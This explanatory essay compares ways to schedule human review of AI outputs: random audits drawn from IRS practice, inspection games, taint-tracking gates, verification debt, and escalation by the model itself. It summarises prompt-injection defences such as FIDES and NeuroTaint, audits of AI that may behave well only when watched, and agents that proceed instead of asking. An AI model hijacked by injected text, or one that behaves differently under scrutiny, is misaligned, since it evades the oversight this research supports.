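Value can matter when choosing what to check, even if people can only predict it. Black and colleagues compared models that predict whether a taxpayer has misreported with models that predict how much they misreported. Choosing audits by the predicted amount shifted them towards people with high incomes and recovered significantly more tax.

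### How the US tax authority combines random and targeted audits

The IRS audits some tax returns at random to learn about compliance and targets others to collect money. Its National Research Program draws a stratified random sample of returns and examines them almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between tax owed and tax paid), spot new kinds of noncompliance, and train the score that selects many of its targeted audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS does not train that score on the targeted audits.

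The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2021. The IRS now draws 1,500 of these so that every return has some chance of selection, with extra attention to unfamiliar kinds of noncompliance, and chooses the other 2,500 from returns likely to lead to a large tax change. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample makes the overall estimate less certain and may make it harder to measure particular kinds of income. For example, the sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. Targeted audits are also under pressure, with new audits of individual returns falling by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to CFO Brew, which cites the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

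A random audit also misses whatever the auditor fails to notice. The IRS applies a statistical correction for this, which raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a pilot, two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally found different problems. In the example, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would measure a 4% error rate when the true rate is 5%.

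Henderson and colleagues looked for a way to collect money and measure the tax gap with the same audits. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in. The IRS can reserve some audits for the very highest predictions.
2. A formula converts the predictions into weights. One setting controls how strongly the weights favour high predictions.
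3. The method groups returns with similar weights, picks a group with probability proportional to its average weight, and then picks a return within the group at random. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
4. After the audits, each result counts in inverse proportion to the return's chance of selection. A return that had one chance in 100 stands in for 100 returns.

They tested it on past research audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

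| Way of choosing returns | Extra tax found | Average bias of the tax-gap estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits and removed nearly all the bias. The differences in revenue among the three targeted methods are within the margin of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates had a spread of 31% (last column), so a single estimate was typically further from the truth than one from auditing the highest predictions. But its errors cancel out over many years, while a bias persists, and nobody can measure that bias without a random sample. A more cautious setting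 found $40.5 million and reduced the spread to 24.5%.

The third row may be the most useful for a review team. Assigning a tenth of the audits at random cost little revenue and removed more than half of the bias. Suppose the team in the example gives 45 reviews to the outputs with the highest risk scores and 5 to a random draw from the rest. If the 8 critical outputs in the top 50 by score are spread evenly through it, this prevents about 30.8 units of harm, compared with 33.7 when all reviews go to the highest scores. Over a year, the team would review 260 randomly drawn outputs, enough to notice a common error among the lower-scored outputs but probably not a rare one.

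### Random checks as a deterrent

People may take more care if they know that someone might check their work. Game theorists study this in inspection games, which grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s, according to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*. Suppose a developer gains b by submitting AI-written code unread. If an audit exposes this, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty F. With an audit probability of p, submitting unread code brings an average of

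(1 − p) × b − p × F

This is zero or less when p is at least b ÷ (b + F). If a team audits 5% of outputs, the penalty has to be at least 19 times the gain. If audits expose only 80% of the cases they cover, the effective probability is 4% and the penalty has to be at least 24 times the gain.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to companies that handle personal data. If an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those, the chance of catching any given deficiency is 32%. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 69%. The paper recommends improving detection and targeting before hiring more auditors.

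A larger penalty can backfire if auditors decide how often to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI training as an inspection game, in which one model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. At the game's equilibrium, where the two models may never settle in practice, a larger penalty reduces auditing but leaves the share of good answers unchanged, because auditing is no longer worthwhile once most answers are good. A fixed random quota avoids this problem by taking the decision away from the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose sending a hidden random share of the unflagged answers to a separate judge.

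*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits, in addition to audits triggered by warning signs, for AI systems that might behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

Deterrence only affects behaviour that responds to incentives. The date bug was an ordinary mistake that benefited nobody, so no penalty would have prevented it. But audits like those Bodkin and colleagues propose might have given the person responsible for the agent a reason to test the function on 31 January.

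### When one error leads to others

The calculations so far treat each error as separate, but AI systems can make the same mistake many times. An agent that mishandles the end of January in one function may do so wherever it adds months, and a wrong instruction in a shared prompt can affect everything the agent produces from it. A reviewer who finds one of these errors and works out what caused it can look for the others.

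With random review, each error in the example has a 5% × 80% = 4% chance of discovery. If k errors share a cause, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.96^k. The table shows how much harm random review would prevent if finding one error led the team to correct all the others with the same cause, without extra work and in time to prevent the harm.

| Errors that share each cause | Chance of finding a given cause | Expected harm prevented |
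|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6 |
| 5 | 18% | 28 |
| 10 | 34% | 50 |
| 50 | 87% | 130 |

The last figure is higher than the 81.2 units for perfect foresight because the perfect-foresight calculation assumed that a review corrects only the output reviewed. Other ways of choosing the 50 outputs would also gain if a review could correct more than one output. If a shared error is equally common everywhere, reviewers who follow a risk score are as likely to find it as reviewers who choose at random. Random selection does better when the error is concentrated in outputs with low risk scores, such as routine automated edits that nobody would otherwise read.

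This benefit depends on how easily a team can trace the other errors. Searching a codebase for copies of a faulty date calculation may take minutes. But if an agent has misunderstood what a customer wanted, the error may look different in every output, and someone may have to reread them all.

Shared causes also limit how far reviewers can generalize from a clean sample. Fifty clean reviews from last week are weak evidence about this week if the team has since changed the model or the prompt, because one change can introduce the same error into hundreds of outputs. And if all 50 reviewed outputs came from one agent on one afternoon, they may be weak evidence even about the rest of last week's work. Bodkin and colleagues also assume in their table that failures are independent. If failures cluster in a few teams, a sample drawn from only some teams could miss them entirely.

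## Third view: review an output when something comes to depend on it

On the third view, reviewers should wait and read an output only when something important is about to rely on it. A risk score, by contrast, has to rank outputs before anyone knows which will matter. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 outputs never matter much, yet they received 42 of the 50 reviews allocated using the better of the two risk scores.

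Waiting avoids reviewing work that nobody goes on to use, such as an abandoned draft or a script that someone runs once. It also lets the reviewer see how the output will be used. Someone reading the date function when it was new would have had an internal calendar in mind, while someone reading it when the billing developer chose it would know that customers sign up on the 31st and would have good reason to test the end of January. The later reviewer could also check whether a function that works for a calendar suits billing at all. So a review at the point of use may have a higher detection rate as well as a better estimate of harm.

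The amount of review this saves depends on how much of a team's output goes unused. If every change goes straight into a live product, almost no review can be postponed.

Waiting also requires someone to notice that the important use has begun. The reviewer of the billing change saw only a call to an existing function with a suitable name. To prompt a review, something would have had to record that nobody had read the function and carry that record to the billing code. Computer security has had methods for doing this for fifty years.

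### How taint analysis works

Taint analysis tracks where data from a suspect origin ends up. Take an online shop that builds database commands from text that visitors type into a form. A visitor could type a database command of their own, so the program needs to know which text came from visitors. The method has four parts:

- A source is a point where suspect data enters, here the form. The program attaches a label to everything that comes from it.
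- Propagation means that a result takes the labels of its inputs. If the program joins a visitor's name to a greeting, the greeting carries the label too.
- A sink is a point where suspect data could do damage, here the database. The program checks for the label there and stops if it finds one.
- Clearing removes the label once something has made the data safe, such as a function that strips out any commands.

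Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalized the propagation rule to keep data secret. Every piece of data has a security class, and a result's class combines the classes of everything that went into it. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Denning also showed that if each step obeys the rule, any sequence of steps does too, so a system can check one step at a time.

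Data can also affect a result without appearing in it. In Denning's example, a program sets b to 0 if a is 0. If b started with another value, anyone who sees b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. Tracking copied values would miss this, so a tracker can also label the condition and pass that label to every step that depends on it. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents' plans, where each step inside a branch or loop inherits the label of the condition that controls it. Similarly, if an unread analysis determines which of two suppliers a company pays, the payment depends on the analysis but contains none of its text.

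### A label that means "not yet reviewed"

A team can use taint analysis to schedule review by changing what the label means and treating the sink as a gate. Work may not pass the gate until people have either reviewed the outputs it depends on or accepted the risk those outputs carry.

| Part | In security | In scheduling review |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Data from outside, such as a stranger's email | Any new AI output |
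| Label | "Untrusted" or "secret" | "Not yet reviewed", with the output's name |
| Sink | A risky action, such as sending a file | A gate, such as entry to the billing system |
| Clearing | A trusted person or process approves the data | A person reviews the output |

This view adapts the tracking systems described below, which researchers built to stop attacks and leaks. Their experiments do not test how well the same methods would direct reviewers.

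Suppose helper A is the date function. B uses A to find each customer's next charge date, and C uses A to work out how many days the charge covers. The billing job D uses both B and C. Each output starts with its own name as a label and adds the labels of whatever it uses.

| Output | Uses | Labels before any review | Labels after a review of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | A | none |
| B | A | A, B | B |
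| C | A | A, C | C |
| D | B and C | A, B, C, D | B, C, D |

At the gate in front of D, the team has to review four outputs. A counts once, even though D depends on it through two routes. If each output independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Reviewing only D's own code would address about a quarter of that risk.

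D needs a check in any case, because it charges the customers. Reviewers should check A first among the three outputs behind it. An error in A gives B and C the same wrong date, so comparing B with C would not reveal it. If reviewers read B and C first and then had to correct A, they might have to reread both, though this would be rare because a review of A finds an error only 4% of the time (5% × 80%). The bigger gain is that one review of A clears its label from B, C, D and every later job that uses A, while a review of B clears a label only from B and D.

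Sometimes testing D directly is faster than reading what lies behind it. The team could run the billing job for imaginary customers who sign up on each day of the year, and check that each gets exactly one bill in every calendar month. That would expose the date bug without anyone opening A. Such a test can replace the reading under three conditions:

- The tester knows the right answer independently. If the test calls A to calculate the expected date, the wrong answer will pass.
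- The test covers the cases D will meet in use.
- Any harm from A, B or C would show up in D's results. The test would miss a version of B that also copied card numbers into a log.

Passing the test allows only D to go ahead. A keeps its label, because a later job may use it in ways that billing never does. For many outputs, such as a memo recommending a merger, nobody can write such a test.

### Verification debt

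Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose a similar scheme for scientific research, where an AI can take moments to produce a claim that an expert needs days to assess. They define verification debt as the checking that remains to be done before people can rely on a contribution. The debt begins when someone uses an unchecked contribution in a later claim or decision. Until then, a speculative idea can stay unverified as long as everyone can see that it is provisional.

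By this definition, the date function had some debt from the first day, because the calendar page relied on it. When the billing developer adopted the function, the amount of unfinished checking stayed the same but the possible consequences became far greater, so a count of unread outputs would not have shown the change. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest tracking the age, consequence and dependency depth of unchecked items as well as their number.

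They would have researchers keep a map of their questions, claims, assumptions, sources, tests and outcomes. Arrows show which items depend on which, and each item records who or what produced it and whether anyone has checked it. Before the project passes a decision gate, an accountable person must make sure the debt behind it is resolved, or explicitly accept what remains. In one of their examples, a researcher's claim leads to a second claim from an AI, which has not yet been tested. The gate stays closed until someone runs the test. If an assumption later proves wrong, everything that depends on it goes back for review. A label can therefore return after a reviewer has cleared it, which the simple version of taint analysis does not provide for.

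The scheme has to let people accept debt, since research would stop if they had to verify everything. This is also the easiest part to abuse, because a busy manager can accept one debt after another without looking. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that recording a check may hide the fact that it was superficial, and that a polished map may make a weak argument look sound. They present the scheme as a proposal and call for studies that compare it with ordinary AI-assisted work and include the time it takes to maintain the map.

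One of their examples is OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, which were at various stages of verification. Under the third view, mathematicians would first review the results that other proofs are about to use.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to order the checks within one piece of research. Authors would submit a package that links each claim to its evidence, its code and the other claims that depend on it. An AI reviewer would first test the claims that the authors list as contributions and those with the most dependents. It would run small-scale tests, without seeing the reported results, until it had used up a set computing budget. It would mark the remaining claims "unverified". People would then judge the work's significance and novelty.

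The four outputs in the billing case show why both criteria are useful. A has three dependents, B and C have one each, and D has none. Ranking by number of dependents alone would put D last, even though D sends out the bills. Liu and colleagues' main experiments measure how well AI agents understand, reproduce and extend research from such packages, so they do not show whether this order finds the most important errors.

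All of these schemes need a record of what depends on what. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up an AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code in total. No team could review all of that before opening a gate, so teams have to decide what to trust without reading it. Some dependencies are not listed anywhere. For example, a program may work only while a prompt keeps producing the same output format. A gate would let work through even if such a dependency had not been reviewed, because nothing had recorded it.

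### The gate in the example

Suppose that 60 of the week's 1,000 outputs come to feed something behind a gate: all 20 critical outputs and 40 others. If reviewers choose 50 of the 60 at random, they will read 16.7 critical outputs and 33.3 others on average. This prevents

16.7 × 4 + 33.3 × 0.04 = 68 units of harm

if no error does damage before its output reaches the gate. That is twice what the better risk score prevents, and not far below the 81.2 units for perfect foresight of importance.

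If the team holds back the other ten outputs and another 60 arrive each week, the queue grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year, more than ten weeks of work. If someone instead accepts the risk of releasing them unread, an average of 3.3 critical outputs go through each week. The team may be able to do better by using what it learns at the gate to decide what to read first. For example, a reviewer could read an output that feeds the billing run before one that feeds a staff newsletter. If this always separated the critical outputs from the rest, the 50 reviews would prevent the full 81.2 units.

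People also have to predict which uses will be dangerous, such as charging customers or publishing results, so that they can put gates there. That should be easier than predicting the importance of each output, because there are fewer such uses and they change slowly. But some uses pass no gate, such as when a director reads an AI-written memo and then makes a decision in a meeting. If five of the 20 critical outputs took effect this way, 55 outputs would reach the gate and the 50 reviews would prevent about 56 units.

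### Tracking what a language model relied on

Software tools can usually record when one piece of code calls another, but when an agent reads ten documents and writes an eleventh, nothing in the new document shows which of the ten it relied on. Security researchers have worked on this problem because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. If the agent obeys them, it may send the attacker a private file.

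*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two early systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that keep suspect text away from the model that makes the plan. Both store the text in named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. A second, isolated model can read the text and answer questions about it. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. In FIDES, the planning model may open a variable, but everything in its context (the text it is working from) then counts as untrusted, which restricts what it can do next.

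*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which labels messages, tool calls and results, and checks the labels before any consequential action. FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues then measured how much such tracking could reduce the need for human approval. They ran agents on AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals needed for the tasks the agents completed. An agent that needed permission for every consequential action required 48.2 approvals on average. Basic label tracking reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates. The researchers simulated the approvals, assuming that a person would grant each one.

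The paper's own system, Prudentia, can also request approval of a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, a person can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. Reviewing A before the jobs that use it reduces the number of reviews in the same way.

This is encouraging for the third view, but it doesn't show that people can safely skip the remaining checks for ordinary mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues point out that tracking flows cannot catch hallucinations or misread tasks. FIDES also trusts the planning model and treats outside data as suspect, whereas review has to treat the model's own work as suspect, so much more data starts out labeled as suspect.

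### Finding flows after the fact

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's records after a run to find which sources affected which actions. It keeps a graph of sources, stored notes and actions that it saves between sessions. Saving the graph matters for cases like the date function, because a label that disappeared when the agent finished work would be no help seven months later.

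For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first looks for traces of the source in what the agent sent or wrote. It checks for a unique marker it planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both across the whole source and in short passages. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text in the agent's history and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action. This last step is meant to catch influence that leaves no text behind, as in Denning's example.

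Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from the source was meant to affect the action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows caught, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Flows missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, in 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 92.1% | 50.5% |

FIDES raised an alarm in 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without, so its alarms carried almost no information about whether a flow had occurred. But the comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. Costa and colleagues designed it to block risky actions as they happen, and it treats a possible path from source to action as enough reason to intervene. It also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which may reflect how well it fitted them more than its method. Cai and colleagues also designed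 the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is meant to detect. Even so, the result shows that a list of possible paths may reveal little about actual influence.

Those figures come from agents running GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended flows, partly because the stronger model often did not carry out the action, so there was no flow to find. The test therefore does not show how well NeuroTaint would track a strong agent's work on ordinary tasks.

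### When every output carries every label

A language model's whole context may influence everything it writes. If an agent has 30 unread outputs in its context when it writes a function, the cautious rule gives the function 31 labels, one for each output and one of its own. If another agent works from 30 such functions, each with a different history, its output gets 30 × 31 + 1 = 931 labels. After two steps, a gate could list nearly the whole week's work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data carries the label "everything" and tracking is useless.

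The table shows what would happen in the example if the gate listed all 20 critical outputs along with a growing number of others, and reviewers chose 50 from the list at random.

| Outputs listed at the gate | Critical outputs reviewed | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.7 | 68.0 |
| 125 | 8 | 33.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 21.8 |
| 500 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.0 |

With 125 outputs on the list, the gate does no better than the better risk score. With 1,000, it amounts to random review, except that work has to wait until the review is done.

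The problem is older than language models. Denning described systems in which an object's security class could never go down, even after a program had replaced the object's contents. In security, an automatic rule can sometimes clear labels with little effort. But properly clearing a label that means "not yet reviewed" takes a review, and the team has limited capacity for reviews.

One remedy is to arrange the agents so that labels spread less. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks without a real language model. Each agent kept every label it met, including those on messages it only passed on. Labels spread less when agents could talk to each other directly, because fewer messages went through a third agent. They also spread less when more agents shared the work, or when a few agents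 handled all the sensitive tools. For review, this would suggest giving each agent only the files it needs and not routing everything through one coordinator. But direct links add to the monitoring, since five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Labels spread even with ideal links, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to clear them.

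Another remedy is to hide text from the model, as CaMeL and FIDES do. An agent that moves a report without opening it has not relied on the report's contents, so the agent's other work need not take the report's label. But the agent cannot do any task that requires reading the report. Kolluri and colleagues note that strict flow rules had reduced the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

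FIDES can also limit an isolated model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes or no gives an attacker very little room to pass on instructions, so a security rule may let the agent act on it. This reasoning does not work well for review. If the question is whether a patient can safely take a drug, a wrong "yes" could be the most critical error of the week, even though it contains only one bit.

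An output could instead carry labels only from the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those alone. The new response needs only their labels, but the method takes extra computation. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to each part of the input would shift the model's likely output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that record how much information an output carries from each source. A team using either would have to choose a cut-off high enough to keep the list at the gate from filling up again, but low enough to keep real dependencies.

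Security systems have to be cautious here, because an attacker will look for the one flow they miss. A review team can accept missing some flows if this makes the list much shorter, so the less cautious methods may suit review better than they suit security.

A system can also record every possible dependency and decide at the gate which ones are real. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) does this to protect private records. Before an agent sends anything out, a separate model call compares the message with all the labelled records involved and returns either "safe" or "blocked". A review gate could use a similar check to decide whether the billing job relies on each unread output in its history, but the gate would then be only as reliable as the model doing the checking.

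NeuroTaint's results give a rough idea of how much such errors would reduce the harm prevented. Suppose a detector with the same accuracy examined all 1,000 outputs, of which 60 really feed the gate. It would correctly flag about 56 of those and wrongly flag 8% of the other 940, or about 75. Fifty reviews spread over these 131 outputs would prevent about 30 units of harm, slightly less than with the better risk score. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since most of NeuroTaint's false alarms came from scenarios that closely resembled a real flow. Still, when most outputs are irrelevant to a gate, more than half of the flagged outputs can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low.

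For software, a team can avoid much of the problem by tracking what the code runs instead of what the agent read. Ordinary programming tools can show that the billing job runs A, B and C. The other files in the agent's context matter only if they led it to write something wrong, and a review or test of the code may reveal the error whatever its cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between what influenced a result and what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

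A written analysis or a decision has no list of functions to consult. An agent can cite the outputs it relied on, but it may leave out one that shaped its conclusion. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from sources to final result. The third view is therefore easier to apply to code than to advice, where a gate must either rely on the agent's citations or list almost everything the agent read.

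## Fourth view: let the model call for review

On the fourth view, the model that did the work should judge when a person needs to look at an output, and tell that person what to look for. Handing over a decision or an output in this way is called escalation. A reviewer who opens an output at a gate has to work out what assumptions it rests on and where it might be wrong. The model may already have some of this information, because it has read the task and the surrounding files and may have chosen one reading of a vague requirement.

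Flagging a doubt takes the model almost no extra work, because it has already done the reading. If the agent had added a comment to the date function saying that it had not tested dates at the end of a month, a reviewer could have tested 31 January in a minute. A specific flag therefore makes a review faster and more likely to find the error. Even if nobody had acted on the comment at first, it could have stayed with the code, where the billing developer might have seen it seven months later.

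The guesses are getting harder for people to find on their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, the agent took about ten actions for each user instruction. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Someone who took no part in a decision can't easily tell that it was a guess.

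The model can also call for help before it has finished. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a model that keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and hands the task to a stronger model once that estimate falls too low. Stopping early saves work on an attempt that would fail, but continuing for another step may resolve the doubt without a handoff.

### The escalation threshold

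Suppose a model has a chance p of being right, a review costs c, and an error costs L. Going ahead without review loses (1 − p) × L on average. If a reviewer would always find and fix the error, asking is cheaper when c is less than that, which means the model should escalate when

p < 1 − c ÷ L

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should call for review when its confidence is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. At 70% confidence, the expected cost of proceeding without review is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the cost of a review, so the model should call for one. At 80%, the expected cost is only 0.8 times the cost of a review, so it should proceed. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold is 99%, and the model should call for review even at 98% confidence.

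Asking for review is less worthwhile when reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 80% of errors, the thresholds fall to 68.75% and 98.75%. Shaikh's threshold is different because the stronger model replaces the first model's answer instead of checking it. If the stronger model's answer is right with probability q, the first model should hand over its finished work when p < q − c ÷ L. With q at 90%, the two thresholds are 65% and 89%. The second is far below 99% because replacing an answer that is 95% likely to be right with one that is 90% likely to be right makes an error more likely, however high the stakes. Reviewers avoid this problem if they leave correct work unchanged.

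Estimating L is the harder problem for the fourth view. Suppose an error in the date function costs four times as much as a review if only the calendar uses it, and 100 times as much if billing does. If the chance of billing use is 2%, an error costs 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.9 reviews on average, and the agent should ask for review when it is less than 83% sure of its code. If the chance is 10%, that threshold rises to 93%. An agent that is 90% sure should carry on in the first case and ask in the second, but it can't tell from the task which case it is in.

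The model may not have an accurate value for c either. When people can do only 50 reviews, each one takes the place of another, so c includes the harm that the other review would have prevented. An agent working on a single task usually has no information about what else is waiting for review.

### What thresholds models use

In April 2026, two researchers published a test of how closely language models follow this rule. They gave eight models records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, films and Wikipedia comments, and also gave most of them ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars. In each case, the model made a prediction and then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers varied how accurate the predictions could be, which let them infer the accuracy at which each model switched from escalating to acting.

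When an error cost four times as much as a review, the right threshold for acting without review was a 75% chance of being correct. The models' implicit thresholds ran from about 53%, which means acting when barely more likely to be right than wrong, to over 100%, which means escalating even when certain. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and two sizes of Qwen3.5 differed by 25. A team that switches to a new version of the same model could therefore have many times more outputs to review, or almost none, even if the quality of the work stays the same.

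The models also misjudged their own accuracy, each in its own way. A smaller and a larger version from the same family could err in opposite directions. These errors shift the point at which a model asks for review. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points and is meant to ask below 75% will ask only when its true accuracy is below 65%. At a threshold of 99%, a one-point overestimate is enough to make a model that is right 98.5% of the time go ahead when it should ask. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the extra loss from a bad escalation policy depends on how well calibrated the model's estimate is, and that confident mistakes do the most damage.

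Telling a model the costs in the prompt helped mainly when the model could reason at length before answering. With both, escalation decisions came close to the best possible. Fine-tuning a model on worked examples of estimating the accuracy, comparing the costs and then deciding worked better still. Across six cost ratios, from errors costing twice as much as a review to 50 times as much, the fine-tuned model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including those about films, which were not in its training examples.

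However, the prompts in these tests included information about how accurate the predictions were. Without it, the score fell to about 84% on the two kinds of decision that were retested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. This did little harm when an error cost 50 times as much as a review, because any figure in that range leads to the same choice. When an error cost four times as much, the invented figure was close to the point where the correct choice changes, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

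So training can teach a model to apply the rule, but someone still has to supply the accuracy figure and the cost ratio. A team could estimate accuracy from random reviews of the model's past work on similar tasks, but a high threshold takes many reviews. If none of them finds an error, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews, so it takes about 300 to be confident that the model is right at least 99% of the time. In the example, that would use six weeks of the review budget for one kind of task. The cost ratio is harder to supply. The test fixed it in advance, but the date function's ratio changed after the agent had finished.

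### Asking for missing information

Some doubts are easier to recognise, such as those that arise when a task leaves out a fact the model needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague revealed a fact only if a question was aimed at it. No agent could complete a task without getting all the missing facts.

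Given full information, four leading models of early 2026 completed 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they completed only 1% to 39%. Their questions covered 14% to 61% of the missing facts, and 26% to 57% of the questions were relevant. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but then submitted its answer instead of asking.

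Models have since become much better at this. The benchmark's online leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, compared with 4% to 38% for the four models in the original study. Training probably explains part of the improvement. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, it got better at finding gaps and asking precise questions. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

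These results are good evidence that a model can learn to ask for facts it lacks, but weaker evidence about review. Every task in the benchmark has something missing, so the results don't measure how often a model would interrupt people over work that needs no help. The agent also couldn't have learned by asking that billing would one day use its date function, because no colleague knew that yet.

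### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as users interrupted it. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, puts the rates on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for the agent's questions and 7.1% for users' interruptions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

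The agent therefore asks more when the work is harder, as a model that can partly detect its own limits would. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) attributes this partly to training, which puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. But the rates don't show whether it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

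| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops are about how to continue. None of the five common reasons is to have a person check finished work that the agent has doubts about, although asking for test results comes close. The fourth view also needs models to request such checks, and Anthropic's figures provide little information about how often they do.

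Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Part of the shift may just be people changing the default settings, which require approval for every action, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Whatever the cause, a user who approves everything automatically depends more on the agent to stop when it should.

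Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system, so the figure is rough. At that rate, a rule requiring agents to ask before every irreversible action would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. Such a rule would not have triggered a review of the date function, because anyone could have undone that change on the day the agent made it.

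### What false flags cost

An agent that asks for review of everything doesn't help a team that is short of reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) designs an escalation policy for content moderation that accounts for both the harm done by trusting a wrong answer and the review wasted by sending a correct one to a person. A separate model, rather than the language model itself, estimates whether each answer is right, and the designers choose the escalation threshold that works best on cases held back from training.

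With a fixed budget, a false flag can do much more harm than wasting the reviewer's time. In the example, a false flag that pushes a critical output out of the queue loses 4 − 0.04 = 3.96 units.

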